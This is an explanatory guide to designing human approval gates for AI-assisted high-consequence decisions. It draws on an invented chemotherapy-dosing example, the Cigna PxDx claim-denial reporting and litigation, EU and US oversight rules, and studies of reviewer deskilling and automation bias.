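# Designing approval gates for AI-assisted high-consequence decisions

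## What an approval gate is and how one fails

An approval gate is a point at which a proposal cannot take effect until an authorised person accepts it. For example, a pharmacist may have to sign before the pharmacy prepares a dose, and an insurer may need a doctor's signature before it refuses, on medical grounds, to pay for a treatment. Organisations have long used such gates, but now software, much of it AI, drafts decisions faster than people used to make them, and a person accepts or refuses each one. The EU's AI Act also relies on human oversight. According to *Human Oversight in Automated Decision-Making* (2026), a guide by the law firm DLA Piper, the Act requires organisations using high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the competence, training, authority and support to do it.

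Putting a person at an approval gate does little by itself to ensure a careful decision. The approver may think for six minutes before signing or not at all, and the record will look the same. How well the gate works depends on its specification, the written description of who decides, on what evidence, how quickly and with what power to say no.

### One dose, from the AI system to the patient

The hospital and numbers in this example are invented and are not estimates of real pharmacy practice. The hospital's AI system proposes 120 chemotherapy doses a day, 2% of which contain a serious error. Careful review takes 6 minutes per dose and misses 30% of these errors.

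A patient arrives for her third round of carboplatin, a drug whose dose depends on how quickly the kidneys clear it. An AI system calculates a dose from her record, and her oncologist puts it forward. The oncologist is the proposer, the person or team that puts an AI-assisted proposal forward and wants it carried out. The proposal is the exact action (this drug, this amount, this day) together with the version of the data and of the AI system that produced it. The data version matters here because the system used a kidney test from three weeks ago, and the laboratory filed a new one at seven this morning.

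The proposal now goes on hold, which means that nobody has decided on it and the pharmacy prepares nothing. A pharmacist is the reviewer, the person who approves or rejects a proposal at a gate. If she approves it, the pharmacy makes up exactly the dose she saw and a nurse gives it. If anyone changes the amount afterwards, her approval does not cover the change, and the new amount goes on hold as a new proposal. If she rejects it, the dose goes back to the oncologist with a reason, in this case that the kidney result is out of date. If the new result looks so odd that she suspects a laboratory mistake and cannot tell which figure to trust, she escalates, which means passing the decision to someone with more knowledge or authority. The dose stays on hold until that person decides.

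In this invented example, an average of 2.4 of the 120 daily proposals are wrong. The pharmacist's catch rate, the share of wrong proposals that a reviewer rejects, is 70%, so she stops about 1.7 of them and 0.7 reach a patient. Over a seven-day week, the gate reduces serious errors from about seventeen to about five. The 70% rate holds only if reviewers actually spend six minutes on each proposal, which takes 12 hours a day, more than one person's shift. The gate can also cause harm through false rejections, in which a reviewer rejects a correct proposal and a patient has to wait for a drug she needs.

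### Gates and monitoring

The hospital could instead have used monitoring, in which an action proceeds unless someone stops it. The pharmacy would prepare each dose at its scheduled hour while the pharmacist watched a screen with a stop button. She would have the same knowledge and see the same data as before. But if a fire alarm took her off the ward for an hour, every dose due in that hour would go out, including any wrong ones, whereas with a gate the doses would wait.

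If the person overseeing a decision does nothing, a gate therefore delays the action, while monitoring lets it go ahead. Delay can hurt cancer patients too, and some processes cannot wait for consent at all. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a paper from the European Data Protection Supervisor, which supervises data protection in the EU's own institutions, describes how a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018. The safety driver was reportedly watching a television show on her phone. The car would keep moving unless she intervened, so her inattention had the same effect as consent.

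"Human oversight" is a poor term for a specification because it covers both arrangements. The European Data Protection Supervisor defines it as a person monitoring a system, evaluating its decisions and being able to intervene, and identifies the time before an output takes effect as the most consequential. The same paper describes sampling, in which people review a selection of decisions after the organisation has carried them out. Sampling takes little work, but it comes too late for anyone a wrong decision has already harmed. A rule that treats a proposal as approved if nobody objects within an hour is also monitoring, even if it is labelled an approval.

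### The Cigna denials

An approval gate can check almost nothing even when a qualified reviewer signs every decision. American health insurance provides a well-documented example, though the software involved may not count as AI.

In March 2023 ProPublica, an investigative newsroom, reported with The Capitol Forum on a system that the insurer Cigna calls PxDx, short for "procedure to diagnosis". Cigna kept a list of the diagnoses for which it would pay for each test or treatment. When a bill paired a test or treatment with a diagnosis not listed for it, the software marked the claim for denial and passed it to a medical director, a doctor Cigna employs to review claims. Many states require such a doctor to review a claim before an insurer rejects it for medical reasons. In this gate, the denial was the proposal, and the medical director approved it by signing.

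According to internal documents that ProPublica saw, Cigna's doctors signed more than 300,000 denials in two months of 2022 and spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. Spending six minutes on each, as in the invented hospital, would have taken 30,000 hours, or the full-time work of nearly 90 doctors for those two months. One medical director rejected 121,000 claims. Former employees said that the doctors saw no patient records and signed in batches, and one said that 50 claims took ten seconds. Every month the medical directors received a spreadsheet showing how fast they had cleared their PxDx cases.

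Cigna designed PxDx this way to save money. An ordinary denial, with a nurse's screening and a doctor's review, could cost a few hundred dollars to process, so Cigna had found it cheaper to pay for inexpensive tests than to deny the claims. Signing denials in batches removed that cost. When Cigna considered adding a nerve test to the list in 2014, its officials expected to turn down about 17,800 more claims a year and save about $2.4 million, or roughly $135 a claim, and the company added the test. Cigna also estimated that only 5% of people would appeal a PxDx denial. If that held for the 300,000, about 285,000 denials stood without any doctor having read the file.

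Nick van Terheyden, a physician, appealed after Cigna refused to pay $350 for a blood test that showed he had a vitamin D deficiency. A second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because his records showed no earlier deficiency. Seven months after the test, an outside reviewer judged it medically necessary, and Cigna paid. One reversal doesn't show how many of the other denials were wrong, and ProPublica gives no error rate for them.

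Cigna disputed the story, first to the reporters and then in a press release by Cigna Healthcare (2023) and a longer Cigna Healthcare page of "key facts." The company says PxDx is simple sorting technology that uses no algorithm or AI, and that the review denies nobody care because it happens after treatment. It says the review applies to about 50 low-cost procedures, the software pays 94% of the claims it checks, and the denials make up less than 1% of all Cigna's claims. It also says medical directors review the mismatches and have no incentive to deny them.

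Much of this is a fair argument that the stakes were low, but it does not answer the complaint about the review. That complaint concerns the claims outside the 94% that no doctor needed to see, and neither statement includes a time per claim to compare with the 1.2 seconds. Alan Muney, who led the team that built the system, told ProPublica that having doctors review each rejection by hand would be an administrative hassle and would mean hiring many more of them. That may be a good reason to have no gate for a $135 decision, but not to keep the signature and drop the review, particularly if the insurer has told patients that a doctor decides.

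Patients who sued Cigna in California in July 2023 said the company had told them that. Cigna replied that its doctors operated the system, so a medical director did make each decision. Judge Dale Drozd of the US District Court for the Eastern District of California rejected this argument in *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025). In his view, the plan's wording does not allow an algorithm to make the decision while a medical director merely "pushes the button". He added that doctors who spend 1.2 seconds on a request allegedly cannot even oversee the algorithm. At this stage of a case a judge mostly takes the plaintiffs' allegations as true, so he ruled on what such conduct would amount to without deciding whether it happened.

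The judge dismissed all six plaintiffs' claims for the unpaid benefits because they had not identified plan terms that covered their treatments. Three of the six, including the woman the case is named after, lost their other claims too, because Cigna produced evidence that PxDx had never handled their bills and they had no evidence to the contrary. The other three plaintiffs kept their claim that Cigna had breached its duties as administrator of their plans, and two of them also kept their claim under California's unfair-competition law.

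In its formal answer of May 2025, Cigna (2025) again denied that PxDx is an algorithm and denied breaking the federal law on employee benefit plans. According to the two sides' *Joint Stipulation and Proposed Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages of documents by August 2026. The plaintiffs planned to ask in October 2026 for permission to sue on behalf of a class of patients, and an earlier order had set the trial for 30 November 2027. The California court has not yet tested the 1.2-second figure against evidence. A parallel class action is under way in Connecticut. Cigna asked the court to dismiss that case in March 2024 and, according to Law360's *Snyder et al v. Cigna Group et al* (2023), called the news article behind the suit "misleading".

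Congress has mostly asked questions. In May 2023, the House Committee on Energy and Commerce requested documents from Cigna, ProPublica reported. The committee's chair cited a different set of Cigna denials, refusals to authorise treatment in advance under its Medicare Advantage plans. Patients appealed about one in five of these, and about 80% of the appealed denials were overturned. At a House hearing in January 2026, a congressman asked insurance executives about algorithms that deny care without a physician's input. All of them said their companies do not use AI for prior-authorisation denials, according to the American College of Gastroenterology's *Health Insurance CEOs Grilled in Congress* (2026). That answer does not cover PxDx, which runs after treatment and which Cigna says is not AI, but a question about how long a doctor looks at each denial would have covered it.

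### What a specification has to settle

The European Data Protection Supervisor takes four conditions for effective oversight from Sterz and colleagues' *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024). The reviewer needs a way to intervene, access to the relevant information, agency (the real power to overrule the system) and "fitting intentions" (a commitment to reducing risk that takes account of everyone the decision affects). Considered alongside the Cigna case, these conditions cover most but not all of what a specification must address.

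California law requires the reviewer to be a licensed professional competent to evaluate the clinical issues in the request. Cigna's reviewers were doctors, but qualifications alone did not help. The condition about intentions also matters, though a procedure cannot order reviewers to have good ones. The European Data Protection Supervisor describes Robodebt, an Australian scheme that matched tax and welfare records and sent out debt notices. Staff had the power to stop a wrong notice, but managers' targets rewarded volume, and many staff passed notices on without a proper review. A specification can, however, say what managers may count, and such a clause would rule out a monthly table of reviewers' speeds.

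A reviewer needs both information and the time to read it, because neither is useful without the other. The four conditions do not include time, but the European Data Protection Supervisor lists it separately among the organisation's duties. For the carboplatin dose, the reviewer must have this morning's kidney result on the screen and six minutes to read it.

Even a reviewer who has both may go along with the machine. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation when the available evidence contradicts it. Researchers have measured it in radiologists reading mammograms, among others. People defer because the output looks objective or expert, or, as DLA Piper notes, because disagreeing takes more justification than agreeing. By ProPublica's account, Cigna's doctors had no evidence in front of them that could have contradicted a denial, so automation bias doesn't explain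 their decisions. Opening the files would have fixed that problem, but automation bias could then have affected their review.

Two of the four conditions concern freedom to refuse, because a reviewer can have a reject button without permission to use it. In Poland's employment offices, an algorithm sorted job seekers into categories of support. Advisers could formally overrule it, but some local managers discouraged or forbade this, according to the European Data Protection Supervisor.

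The four conditions describe an operator who decides alone. The European Data Protection Supervisor does list the four-eyes principle, under which a second person must agree, among additional safeguards. But a second reviewer may repeat the first one's answer, as the second Cigna doctor did in Van Terheyden's appeal. In that single case, it took someone outside the company to change the answer.

None of the four conditions corresponds to the last question, until when. Expiry means that an approval or a power ends at a set time or event unless someone renews it. If the pharmacist approves a dose at nine and a new blood result arrives at noon, the specification has to make clear whether the nurse may still give that dose at four. The same goes for rules that produce proposals in bulk. Cigna's officials added the nerve test to their list in 2014, expecting that this would lead to thousands of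 denied claims every year, and ProPublica's account mentions no date by which anyone had to review that decision.

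## Deciding which decisions need a gate

The hypothetical hospital can either employ enough pharmacists to spend 12 hours a day on full reviews or decide which doses to release with less than a full review.

The first step is to list the decisions that software affects. DLA Piper recommends marking where a system only advises and where it in effect decides, including cases where the screen design or office routine turns advice into a decision. For example, if an AI system fills in the dose on an order form, and the order goes to the pharmacy unless someone changes it, the system is deciding the dose, even if hospital policy describes it as advisory.

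### Four properties to sort by

Severity is the harm a wrong decision could plausibly do. The worst plausible case matters more here than the average, because an average over thousands of harmless errors can hide a few deaths.

Reversibility is whether someone can undo the decision before it causes harm. A hospital can cancel a chemotherapy order until the nurse starts the infusion, but it can't remove the drug once it is in the patient's body.

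A reversible error still does its full harm if nobody notices it, so the choice of which decisions need a gate should also depend on whether anyone would notice an error afterwards. Chemotherapy dosing errors would often go unnoticed. Low blood counts are common after correct doses, so staff can mistake a low count caused by an overdose for an ordinary side effect. The only sign of an underdose may be a tumour that keeps growing, which also happens to patients on the correct dose.

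The last property is the time available, meaning how long the decision can wait before the delay does harm. The hospital should compare this with the whole wait for review, including time in the queue, because a six-minute review that starts three hours late delays the decision by about three hours.

Together these properties give a procedure:

1. If the worst plausible error is minor, leave the gate out and check a sample of decisions afterwards.
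2. If an error could be serious, ask whether staff would notice it and undo it before it did harm. If they reliably would, monitoring is enough.
3. If they would not, the decision needs a gate, as long as it can wait for one.
4. If it cannot wait, have people approve the action in advance, as a written rule with limits, and review each use afterwards.

The claim that staff would notice an error is hard to verify. Before relying on it, the hospital should look for past errors that staff caught in time.

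### Sorting the hospital's 120 doses

Every chemotherapy dose needs a gate under this procedure, because a wrong dose can kill and most doses can wait a few hours. Sorting can still determine how much review each dose gets. Of the 120 daily proposals (these numbers are also invented), 90 repeat the patient's last dose, 25 change it and 5 are first doses.

| Type of proposal | Number a day | What the pharmacist can compare it with | Treatment |
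|---|---|---|---|
| First dose | 5 | The patient's record and the standard protocol | Full review |
| Changed dose | 25 | The last dose and the reason for the change | Full review |
| Unchanged dose | 90 | The last dose, which a pharmacist approved | The earlier approval carries over |

Fully reviewing only the 30 first and changed doses takes three hours, nine fewer than reviewing all 120. But if the 2% error rate is the same for every type of dose, the 90 unchanged doses contain 1.8 of the day's 2.4 serious errors, and all 1.8 would reach patients. The pharmacist would also miss 0.2 among the other 30, so about 2.0 a day would get through, compared with 0.7 when she reviews everything. Even if unchanged doses held only a quarter of the errors, about 1.1 a day would get through.

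Repeating a previous dose can be dangerous when the patient's condition has changed. Oncologists commonly calculate carboplatin with the Calvert formula, in which the dose in milligrams equals a target exposure multiplied by the sum of the kidneys' filtration rate and 25. For a target of 5 and a filtration rate of 90 millilitres a minute, the dose is 5 × (90 + 25), or 575 mg. If the patient's kidneys then begin to fail and the rate drops to 35, the right dose is 5 × (35 + 25), or 300 mg, and repeating the old one gives her nearly twice as much as she should have. Because the sort sends only changed doses to a pharmacist, a pharmacist would review the AI system's proposal if it correctly lowered the dose to 300 mg, but not if it repeated the dangerous 575 mg.

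The European Data Protection Supervisor considers it a flawed assumption that automated systems will hand control to people in unusual cases. Here the software doesn't flag the case as unusual because it compares only the dose amounts. A better rule would carry an approval over only if the kidney test is recent and close to the result used to set the last dose, the patient's weight is stable, and nobody has prescribed a new drug that interacts with this one. A missing result would send the dose to full review.

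That rule covers only the dangers somebody thought of, so the hospital has to test it before relying on it. For a week, pharmacists could keep reviewing all 120 daily doses while the software records which ones it would have passed. Suppose it would pass 81 of the 90 unchanged doses each day, or 567 in the week. If 2% of those were still wrong, the pharmacists would find about eight errors, and if the rule had cut the rate to 0.2%, they would probably find one or none. Once the rule is in use, they could fully review ten of the 81 each day, chosen at random, before the pharmacy prepares them. They would also review the 30 first and changed doses and the nine unchanged doses that fail the conditions, for a total of 49 reviews a day, or just under five hours.

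### Estimating what people should check

The conditions for carrying over an approval come from pharmacists' knowledge, but a hospital with good records could also estimate statistically where human attention helps most. In earlier research on "learning to defer", a model learns when to hand a whole case to a person. In *When Should Humans Step In?*, Tan, Sagan and colleagues (2026) studied which parts of a case to hand over. They tested this on scientific peer review, which they split into ten aspects such as originality and the rigour of the evidence. An AI model rated every aspect, and a statistical model combined those ratings with human ratings of a few chosen aspects to predict each paper's average reviewer score.

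In the simplest version of the method, the value of asking a person to rate one aspect of a paper is β² × Var(H⊥). H⊥ is the part of the human rating that the AI's rating does not predict, Var(H⊥) is how much that part varies from paper to paper, and β is how strongly it affects the final score. If the AI rates every paper's clarity exactly one point too high, a person doesn't need to check clarity, because the statistical model can subtract the point. People help most when the AI gives nearly every paper the same rating, human ratings differ widely, and those differences affect the outcome.

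Human ratings on three well-chosen aspects predicted the score almost as well as ratings on all ten, with an average error within 0.013 of that for all ten, in tests on up to 3,408 submissions to ICLR, a machine-learning conference. Aspects chosen by importance alone, or by how far the AI and the humans disagreed, predicted the score substantially less well.

No reviewers took part in a live trial, however. The researchers used a language model to extract the "human" ratings from reviews people had already written, and they warn that this probably makes the errors look smaller than they would be in use. The best three aspects were also the same for every paper, so the result supports a fixed checklist more than software that picks out unusual cases. For chemotherapy, a further problem is that the method minimises the average error in predicting reviewers' conclusions, whereas the hospital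 most needs to find rare, severe errors, including ones its reviewers have missed.

### What one approval covers

A reviewer can approve a whole plan, such as six rounds of carboplatin, or each round as it comes due. Approving the plan takes one review instead of six and lets the pharmacist see how the doses add up. This matters for drugs such as doxorubicin, whose risk to the heart grows with the lifetime dose, because each dose can look normal even when the total is too high. But a pharmacist who approves all six rounds at once can't see the blood results for the later rounds. Reviewers also reject plans and single commands at different rates.

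The hospital can combine the two by having her approve the plan together with the conditions for each round. Any round that doesn't meet its conditions then needs a new approval. If nobody can write the conditions for a step in advance, as with deciding whether to operate after the third round, that step needs its own gate.

An approval of a plan or a step holds only for the exact version the pharmacist saw, and the software has to enforce that. It should store the whole proposal when she approves it and compare that record with the current order just before the pharmacy mixes the dose. If the two differ, the software puts the dose back on hold.

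A hospital record changes every time someone takes a temperature, so the specification should list the data the dose depends on. New data outside that list need not reopen the approval. Any change to the dose itself, however small, should reopen the approval, because otherwise the person making the change decides whether it needs review.

Updates to the AI system need their own threshold. Memorandum M-25-21, the White House Office of Management and Budget's 2025 rules on AI for American federal agencies, defines a "significant modification" as a change that alters the AI's impact enough to make earlier evaluations, training or documentation misleading. A change in what an agency uses the system for can also count. The hospital could use the same test to decide when pharmacists must reapprove the sorting rule and existing plans, but it should not leave that judgement to the software's supplier.

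### When nobody answers

The specification has to define what happens to a proposal that stays on hold, or the patient may wait indefinitely. The hospital's software could alert a second pharmacist after 30 minutes and the head of pharmacy after an hour, then return the proposal to the oncologist at the end of the day. The record should list the proposal as lapsed rather than rejected, since nobody decided against it.

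Withholding a drug until someone approves it is a safe default only while the patient can safely go without it. Patients who receive high doses of methotrexate, another chemotherapy drug, need leucovorin afterwards on a strict schedule to protect healthy tissue, and a long delay can be fatal. Requiring separate approval for each leucovorin dose would endanger them whenever a pharmacist was busy. The pharmacist should approve the leucovorin in the same plan as the methotrexate, and the nurse should give it on time unless someone intervenes.

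OMB makes a similar allowance for a safety mechanism that must act immediately to prevent harm. According to the memorandum, requiring a person to approve its activation would be impracticable, but an agency must still decide who oversees the mechanism and who is accountable for it.

### What EU law requires

The EU's AI Act puts its main duties on systems it classes as high-risk. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up text of the Act, shows that this year's amendments left the wording of Articles 14 and 26(2) unchanged. Article 14 requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively, with measures that match the risk, the system's autonomy and the context. Overseers must be able to override an output and halt the system "in a safe state". Article 26(2) requires oversight to be assigned to competent people.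 Neither provision sets a minimum time for a review or generally requires a person to approve an output before it takes effect, so monitoring could apparently satisfy them in many cases.

Article 14(5) of the EU AI Act imposes a gate on remote biometric identification, such as matching a face in a crowd against a database. The organisation may not act on a match until at least two qualified people have "separately verified and confirmed" it, and the system's logs must identify them. How much the second person adds depends on how independently the two work. The two-person rule does not apply in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers it disproportionate, although a false match in those fields can lead to an arrest or a deportation.

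None of these duties applies yet. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending regulation that the European Union adopted in July 2026, set new starting dates. For the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include biometric identification, the duties begin on 2 December 2027. For AI in products covered by the EU safety laws in Annex I, they begin on 2 August 2028. This second group would probably include software that calculates chemotherapy doses, as a medical device. Systems in use before the relevant date are exempt unless their design changes significantly afterwards, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

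### What US federal rules require

M-25-21 binds federal agencies, so it would cover a veterans' hospital but not a private one. Its stricter duties apply to "high-impact" AI, whose output serves as a principal basis for decisions with a significant effect on rights or safety. OMB presumes that AI used as a principal basis for diagnosing or treating patients is high-impact, and an official who disagrees must explain why in writing. For high-impact uses, agencies must test the system before deployment, train its operators and provide suitable human oversight, with a fail-safe where feasible. They must safely stop any use that does not comply. As in the EU, the rules do not require a person to approve every output.

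A system can still be high-impact after a reviewer is added. MeriTalk's *OPM Tells Agencies to Expand AI Across Federal Hiring* reports that the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which oversees federal hiring, addressed this in an August 2026 memo. If an official independently reviews an applicant's record and decides on that basis, OPM generally does not consider the AI output a principal basis for the decision. If officials ratify the output without reviewing the record, the use is high-impact. By that standard, signing denials in batches with no patient file open, as ProPublica described at Cigna, would clearly be high-impact.

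This is a good test, but agencies apply it to themselves. An official documents the conclusion for the agency's chief AI officer, and the agency then avoids the mandatory monitoring that might have shown whether its staff read the records. OPM itself thinks AI that supports the evaluation of applicants is probably not high-impact, as Alder reported in *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026). Agencies must still keep hiring actions auditable, so someone could check them later.

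Chief AI officers can also waive OMB's requirements for a particular system if they find in writing that compliance would increase risk overall or unacceptably impede critical operations. They must report each waiver to OMB within 30 days and recertify it every year. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) has since given its chief AI officer broader power over its internal rules. According to MeriTalk's *Policy Change Lets DHS CAIO Waive AI Limits*, a revised directive lets the officer waive any of its requirements, including bans on particular uses, after consulting other officials and documenting the reasons. One ban forbids relying solely on AI output to arrest someone or deny them a government benefit. Waivers cannot override laws or governmentwide policy, but the new power alarmed experts, as Wilkinson reported in *What's new in Homeland Security's updated AI policy* (2026).

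The DHS revision also requires human oversight only for high-impact uses of AI, whereas the January 2025 version required it for any AI used in significant or final agency decisions. So if an official decides that an AI output is not a principal basis for a decision, the directive also no longer requires a person to oversee that AI.

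## Choosing a competent reviewer and keeping them competent

The hospital's sorting rule leaves 49 doses a day for full review, and each needs a pharmacist who can tell when the AI system is wrong. A pharmacy licence doesn't guarantee this ability, and the European Data Protection Supervisor lists the belief that operators can do the task as a flawed assumption about human oversight. The specification therefore has to describe the reviewer's abilities in testable terms.

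### What the reviewer must be able to do

The pharmacist needs to be able to do the task unaided, because otherwise she can't judge the AI's answer. She also needs to know how this AI system fails, since a pharmacist who expects arithmetic mistakes won't check whether the AI used an out-of-date kidney test. And she needs the current facts of the case. Even a highly skilled specialist who is just back from leave may not know that the patient came in last night with dehydration, which can impair the kidneys.

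These abilities go out of date at different speeds, so one certificate with one expiry date can't cover them all. Skill fades over months, a software update can change how the system fails overnight, and a patient's condition can change within hours.

To test unaided skill, the hospital could give the pharmacist the records of 20 past patients without the AI system's proposals and require her to calculate at least 19 doses correctly. (The pass marks here are invented, like the hospital's other numbers.)

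To test whether a pharmacist knows how the system fails, the hospital could show her 40 past proposals from the version now in use, 20 of them with serious errors typical of that version. She would have to approve at least 18 of the 20 correct ones, so that nobody can pass by rejecting everything. The pass mark for the wrong ones is harder to set because 20 is a small sample. If the hospital wants a catch rate of 70% and requires 14 out of 20, about 39% of the pharmacists who really do catch 70% will fail by chance. With a pass mark of 11, only about 5% of them will fail, but a pharmacist who catches just 40% will have a 13% chance of passing. A longer test would reduce both problems. People look harder in an exam than in routine work, so the hospital also needs seeded errors in the live queue.

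The hospital has to collect the AI's typical errors itself, because a reviewer who sees one patient at a time can't easily see the pattern. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of research on doctors working with AI, describes the Epic Sepsis Model. Hundreds of American hospitals used this model to warn of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Researchers checked it against 38,455 hospital stays and found that it missed two-thirds of sepsis cases and that about 88% of its alerts were false. Clinicians had been using it routinely without recognising this.

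Some of the test errors should be omissions. In a small British study that Sánchez cites, ten breast-screening readers looked at the same cases with and without AI prompts. On cancers the AI had missed, their median detection rate fell from 71% unaided to 39% with the prompts. For the pharmacist, an omission might be a missing warning about a drug that interacts with the chemotherapy.

Each shift needs a check that the reviewer's knowledge of the case is current. The software could accept an approval only from a pharmacist who has taken a handover on that shift and opened every relevant result filed since the AI system made its proposal. Because a pharmacist can open a result without reading it, a supervisor could also pick a few approvals each week and ask the pharmacist who gave each one which kidney test the dose was based on.

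### How licensed trades do it

American nuclear regulations cover both an operator's skill and her knowledge of the plant's current state. Under *Subpart F—Licenses* in the eCFR, the US government's online edition of its regulations, a reactor operator's licence is valid for one plant and for the controls it names. To keep the licence active at a power reactor, she must work at least seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts in the role every calendar quarter. If she falls short, she can return only after 40 hours on shift under a licensed colleague's direction, including a complete tour of the plant and the handovers between shifts. The tour and handovers update her knowledge as much as they restore her skill. In Part 53, a separate set of reactor rules, eCFR's *§ 53.780 Training, examination, and proficiency program* explicitly requires the plant's programme to maintain both proficiency and "familiarity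 with plant status".

The NRC, the US nuclear regulator, also requires operators to pass a written examination every two years and an operating test every year. In training, they practise starting up and shutting down the reactor, controlling the steam generators by hand and responding to a loss of coolant every year. Every two years they practise responding to the failure of an automatic control system that affects the nuclear reaction. They can do much of this on a simulator. Under Part 53, anyone who fails or misses the two-yearly examination must stop licensed work until they have completed any necessary retraining and passed a retake. Under the older rules, operators' licences expire after six years regardless of test results.

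Pilots have shorter deadlines. eCFR's *§ 61.57 Recent flight experience* generally forbids a pilot to command a flight with passengers unless she has made three takeoffs and three landings in the past 90 days while handling the controls alone. To carry passengers at night, she must have made three of each in the dark. To fly in cloud, she needs six instrument approaches in the past six months, and if she has been out of date for more than six months, she must pass a check, for example with an examiner or an instructor. Airline pilots need three takeoffs and landings in 90 days in the type of aeroplane they fly, and eCFR's *§ 121.439 Pilot qualification* lets them use an approved simulator.

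The most useful precedent for AI is the rule for pilots who use night-vision goggles. To carry passengers while wearing them, a pilot must have practised switching from the goggles to unaided flight and back three times in the past two months, or pass a proficiency check. The rule treats working without the aid and coping with its loss as skills that need their own practice.

US rules for mammography rely on how many mammograms a doctor has read. A doctor must have read at least 960 in the previous 24 months, and a newcomer must read 240 within six months under direct supervision (eCFR). Under the 2015 rules, a doctor who fell below 960 had to read either 240 under supervision or enough to return to 960, whichever was fewer (Code of Federal Regulations, 2015). The FDA, which proposed standards of this kind, acknowledged that there was no continuing test of competence (FDA, 1996).

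Requiring a reviewer to read a set number of cases is a weak substitute for testing her. In MASAI, a Swedish screening trial that Sánchez reviews, standard reading found 5 cancers per 1,000 women. At that rate, the 960 mammograms a radiologist must read over two years would include about five cancers that readers detect. That gives her few chances to practise finding them and her supervisors little evidence of how many she misses. Mammograms read with AI also appear to count toward the 960. If so, a radiologist could meet the requirement without reading any unaided.

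Hospitals should copy the structure of these rules more than the numbers, because the regulations contain no evidence that five shifts or 960 mammograms is the amount of practice needed to stay competent.

### Whether using AI erodes skill

Rules on recent practice assume that people lose skills they don't use. The best-known evidence that AI can cause this comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI software can mark suspicious spots on the video as the doctor works. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*, 2025) examined how doctors who regularly used such software performed without it.

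The researchers looked back at 1,443 colonoscopies that 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres had done without AI. The doctors found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%) in the three months before the centres introduced AI, and in 145 of 648 (22.4%) in the three months afterwards. The difference is 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

This was a before-and-after comparison, not a randomised trial, so the season or the mix of patients could explain some of the drop. For example, HMP Global Learning Network reports that the odds of finding an adenoma were 3.6 times as high in patients aged 60 or over. The researchers still found lower odds after AI exposure when they adjusted for age and sex, but they couldn't adjust for everything. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, warned in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss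 of skills* (2025) against concluding that AI alone caused the decline. But Omer Ahmad of University College London said that the findings "temper the current enthusiasm" for adopting AI quickly, according to Digital Health's *AI assistance may lead to loss of skills in health professionals*.

A Norwegian trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), then found no lasting loss of skill. (Yuichi Mori also worked on the Polish study.) The trial followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again, and measured how often each doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres. Among the six experienced doctors, the rate was 28.3% before AI, 26.7% with it and 27.2% after its removal, and chance could explain the differences. The seven less experienced doctors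 went from 31.9% to 39.5% with AI, then to 36.3% without it. After adjustment for differences between patients, their rates before AI and after its removal were almost the same.

The two studies may both be right. Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish doctors were still using AI for other patients when the researchers measured their unaided work, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. So the loss may fade after doctors stop using AI. The Norwegian trial could also have missed a real loss. It didn't count polyps under 5 millimetres, and three of the less experienced doctors did 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase. The less experienced doctors were also still learning during their roughly two years in the trial, which could have hidden a decline.

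The Polish situation is the relevant one for the hospital because its pharmacists will use the AI system nearly every day and have to manage without it when it fails. Recovering their skill some months after the hospital abandoned AI wouldn't help them much.

Regular unaided practice may not be enough to keep a reviewer competent if nobody tells her what she missed. In the Polish study, the 19 doctors did 648 colonoscopies without AI in the second period, or about 11 each per month, and their detection rate still fell. A pharmacist can get feedback by calculating a dose herself before she sees the AI system's proposal and then comparing the two.

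### What training can do

Training courses, which many organisations will prefer, may not be enough to protect reviewers from an AI's errors. In a 2025 randomised trial by Qazi and colleagues, which Sánchez reviews, all 44 doctors had completed a 20-hour programme on AI literacy. They worked through six written cases and could consult a language model whenever they liked. The researchers planted clinically significant errors in the model's suggestions for three of the cases, but only for one group. The doctors in that group reasoned less accurately than those who received the unaltered suggestions.

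So 20 hours of training didn't make these doctors immune to bad advice. The trial can't show whether training helped, because it included no untrained doctors. To find out, researchers would have to give both trained and untrained doctors correct and erroneous advice, and compare how much the errors harmed each group's performance. Sánchez found no other randomised trial on the question in a non-exhaustive search of the literature up to August 2026.

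Until someone runs that trial, a course certificate shouldn't count as a qualification. The hospital can still offer courses, preferably about its own system, because a pharmacist won't learn from a general course that this system is slow to pick up new kidney results. She should have to pass the test afterwards to qualify.

### Rank and qualification

The hospital's software passes an unanswered proposal to the head of pharmacy after an hour. If she hasn't reviewed a chemotherapy dose since her promotion five years ago, she is less able to judge the proposal than the pharmacist who didn't answer.

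Seniority is a poor guide to current ability. In the Norwegian trial, the less experienced doctors found polyps more often than the experienced ones in all three phases. The less experienced doctors may have had different patients or overestimated polyp size, but they may also have looked more carefully. Before AI was introduced, detection rates among the experienced doctors ranged from 11.6% to 37.3%. In mammography, experience reduces automation bias but does not eliminate it.

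American reactor rules require senior operators to work the same minimum number of shifts as the people they direct. The hospital should likewise escalate to the next qualified reviewer, regardless of rank. A manager without the qualification can call in more staff or decide which patients come first, but the system shouldn't let her approve a dose.

### When the AI system is better than the reviewer

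For some tasks, no available reviewer can match the AI system. Sánchez describes a randomised trial by Goh and colleagues in which 50 doctors worked through complex written cases. Doctors with access to GPT-4 scored a median of 76% for diagnostic reasoning, and those without it scored 74%, a difference that chance could explain. GPT-4 on its own scored 92%, much higher than the doctors who could consult it.

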